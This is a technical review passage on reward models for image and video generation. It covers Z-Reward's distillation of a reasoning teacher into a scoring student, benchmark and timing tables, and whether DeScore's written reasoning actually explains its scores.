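The teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, writes its reasoning and then assigns a probability $q(s)$ to each possible rating $s$. The score is the average rating, weighted by those probabilities:

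$$\mu = \sum_s s\, q(s)$$

Here are two invented cases in which the most likely rating is 4.

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| Second image | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.2 |

Like RewardDance, the teacher gets a continuous score from token probabilities, but it does so after writing its reasoning.

The team trains the teacher with a version of GRPO whose reward depends on distance. If $\hat{s}$ is the human rating, the first part of the reward is

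$$r = 1 - \frac{|\mu - \hat{s}|}{4}$$

because the scale is four points wide. If the correct rating is 5, a score of 4 earns 0.75 and a score of 1 earns nothing. A second part of the reward works in the same way for the gap between two images made from the same prompt. If people rated them 4 and 3.5, the reward is highest when the scores differ by exactly 0.5. The Bradley-Terry loss, in contrast, keeps pushing the two scores further apart.

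The team also applies two losses directly to the scores, one for the individual ratings and one for the gaps. The first is an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct rating, which ignores how far a wrong rating is from the correct one, a problem Yuan Wang and colleagues also point out. The other terms compensate for this.

The student, Qwen3.5-9B, receives the same image and prompt and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities with the loss

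$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\left(q_{\mathrm{teacher}}(s \mid \text{image, prompt, reasoning})\,\|\,q_{\mathrm{student}}(s \mid \text{image, prompt})\right)$$

This loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student never learns to write the reasoning. If the teacher gives different probabilities after different chains of thought, the best the student can do is learn their average. This may help the student, because the average is steadier than a single attempt.

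### How much of the gain comes from reasoning?

The table gives preference accuracy, in per cent, on the team's own test set for both sizes of Qwen3.5. The team calls its method for training the teacher Group-wise Direct Score Optimization (GDSO).

| Training method | Writes reasoning when scoring | 27B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuning on ratings | No | 81.4 | 74.6 |
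| RewardDance's method | No | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| GDSO | Yes | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Learning from the 27B teacher | No | – | 88.6 |

The student comes within a point of a teacher three times its size and is 4.6 points ahead of a 9B model that writes out its reasoning. A 9B student trained instead to reason like the teacher reached only 83.1%. For a small model, learning a large model's scores worked better than learning to write similar reasoning.

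The results don't establish Jin and colleagues' claim that the student has internalised the teacher's reasoning. The student learned from a larger model's full set of probabilities, which contain more information than a single human rating. A 27B teacher trained on the same ratings and gaps without writing any reasoning might have produced an equally good student. Without that comparison, GDSO's eight-point gain for the 27B teacher can't all be attributed to reasoning either, because GDSO adds both reasoning and new losses to fine-tuning on ratings.

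The comparison with GRPO comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, but the result depends on model size. GRPO with reasoning beat RewardDance's method by 1.7 points at 27B and lost to it by 1.2 points at 9B. The team suggests that the smaller model doesn't reason well enough to find useful arguments on its own.

Calculating the reward from the probabilities also worked better than reading the rating from the text, with both GRPO and GDSO. This supports the complaint that identical tokens hide useful differences. But all these results come from one internal test set, and the team reports none on public benchmarks, so the 88.6% can't be compared with the accuracies of other reward models.

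Most of the remaining errors are on pairs with similar human ratings. When the two human ratings differed by more than half a point, the student was right on 98.0% of pairs and the teacher on 98.9%.

The student's score is differentiable, so the team used its gradient to train an image generator directly, as RewardDance does. Annotators then compared images from the trained and original generators on 400 new prompts, without knowing which generator had made which image. They preferred the trained generator's images more often, by 41.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the generator had not merely learned to exploit the score. But the team didn't train the generator with a rival reward model, so the effect of the teacher's reasoning on the images is unknown.

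### What the reasoning costs to run

Z-Reward's 9B reasoning models write about 750 tokens per judgement, while the student writes one token. Scoring 16 images on four dimensions each would take about 48,000 tokens with a reasoning model and 64 with the student. The difference in time is proportionally smaller, because every model still has to process the image and the prompt. Jin and colleagues don't report the times.

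*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* does report times for complete steps of generator training, in seconds.

| Reward model | Written reasoning | FLUX.1-dev, images | Wan2.1, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | No | 102 | – |
| HPSv3 | No | 103 | – |
| UnifiedReward | No long reasoning | 109 | – |
| VideoReward | No | – | 285 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Yes, fixed criteria | 124 | 328 |
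| UnifiedReward-Flex | Yes, flexible criteria | 143 | 336 |

With UnifiedReward-Think, a training step takes 20% longer than with HPSv3 on images and 15% longer than with VideoReward on video. With UnifiedReward-Flex, it takes 39% longer on images and 18% longer on video. The increases are modest because generating the images or videos and updating the generator take most of the time with any reward model. In the time needed for 100 image-training steps with UnifiedReward-Flex, a developer could run about 139 with HPSv3. But UnifiedReward-Flex produced a better generator on FLUX.1-dev, so the extra time can be worthwhile.

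These percentages wouldn't apply to filtering an existing dataset, where nothing is generated and the reward model accounts for nearly all of the time. In VR-Thinker's tests, UnifiedReward-Think took six times as long per judgement as UnifiedReward. The reward model would also take up a larger share of training time if the generator were faster.

DeScore still has to generate its reasoning before its separate head can score a video, and its training rewards reasoning of at least 2,000 tokens. The separate head makes training more stable, but only Z-Reward's student scores without generating text.

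### When the score no longer needs the reasons

Yuan Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that DeScore can give an accurate score after imperfect reasoning, and for a reward model it is. If the model writes that there are two balls and the video shows three, a scoring head that also uses the frames may still give a low score. But a reader looking for the reason for that score would read that the balls were correct. The more often the head overrides errors in the text, the less the text can explain the score.

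The team calls DeScore interpretable because it writes detailed reasoning, and shows that masking makes the scoring token attend more to the video. Attention here means how heavily a token weights other tokens. High attention to part of the input doesn't prove that that part changed the score, and more attention to the video is, if anything, a reason to expect the written reasoning to influence the score less.

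DeScore's separate head makes that influence easy to test. A researcher could keep the video fixed, change "three balls" to "two balls" in the reasoning, and run the head again. If the score rose, the statement had affected it. The researcher could also delete the reasoning, since the head was also trained to score without it, or insert reasoning about another video. The published ablations compare models trained with and without reasoning, but don't alter the reasoning at scoring time.

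A simpler check is to compare the scoring head's number with the overall rating that DeScore's instructions ask the model to include in its text. If the text rates one video higher and the head scores the other higher, the text doesn't account for the head's ranking. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the text does account for it, since both ratings could depend on a factor the text doesn't mention.

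Z-Reward's teacher has a related problem. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the direct losses can make its score depend more on the supervision than on the reasoning. They think this happens in a minority of cases, but report no measurement. They suggest adding a consistency check in future work.

The student gives four separate scores, so a developer can see that an image scored badly on text alignment, but not which object was wrong. The developer could run the teacher on the same image and read its reasoning, but that would explain the teacher's score rather than the student's. Suppose the teacher detects the third ball in half of its attempts and gives the image a 2 for alignment, but misses it in the other half and gives a 4. A student that learned the average would give a 3, and neither explanation would lead to that score.
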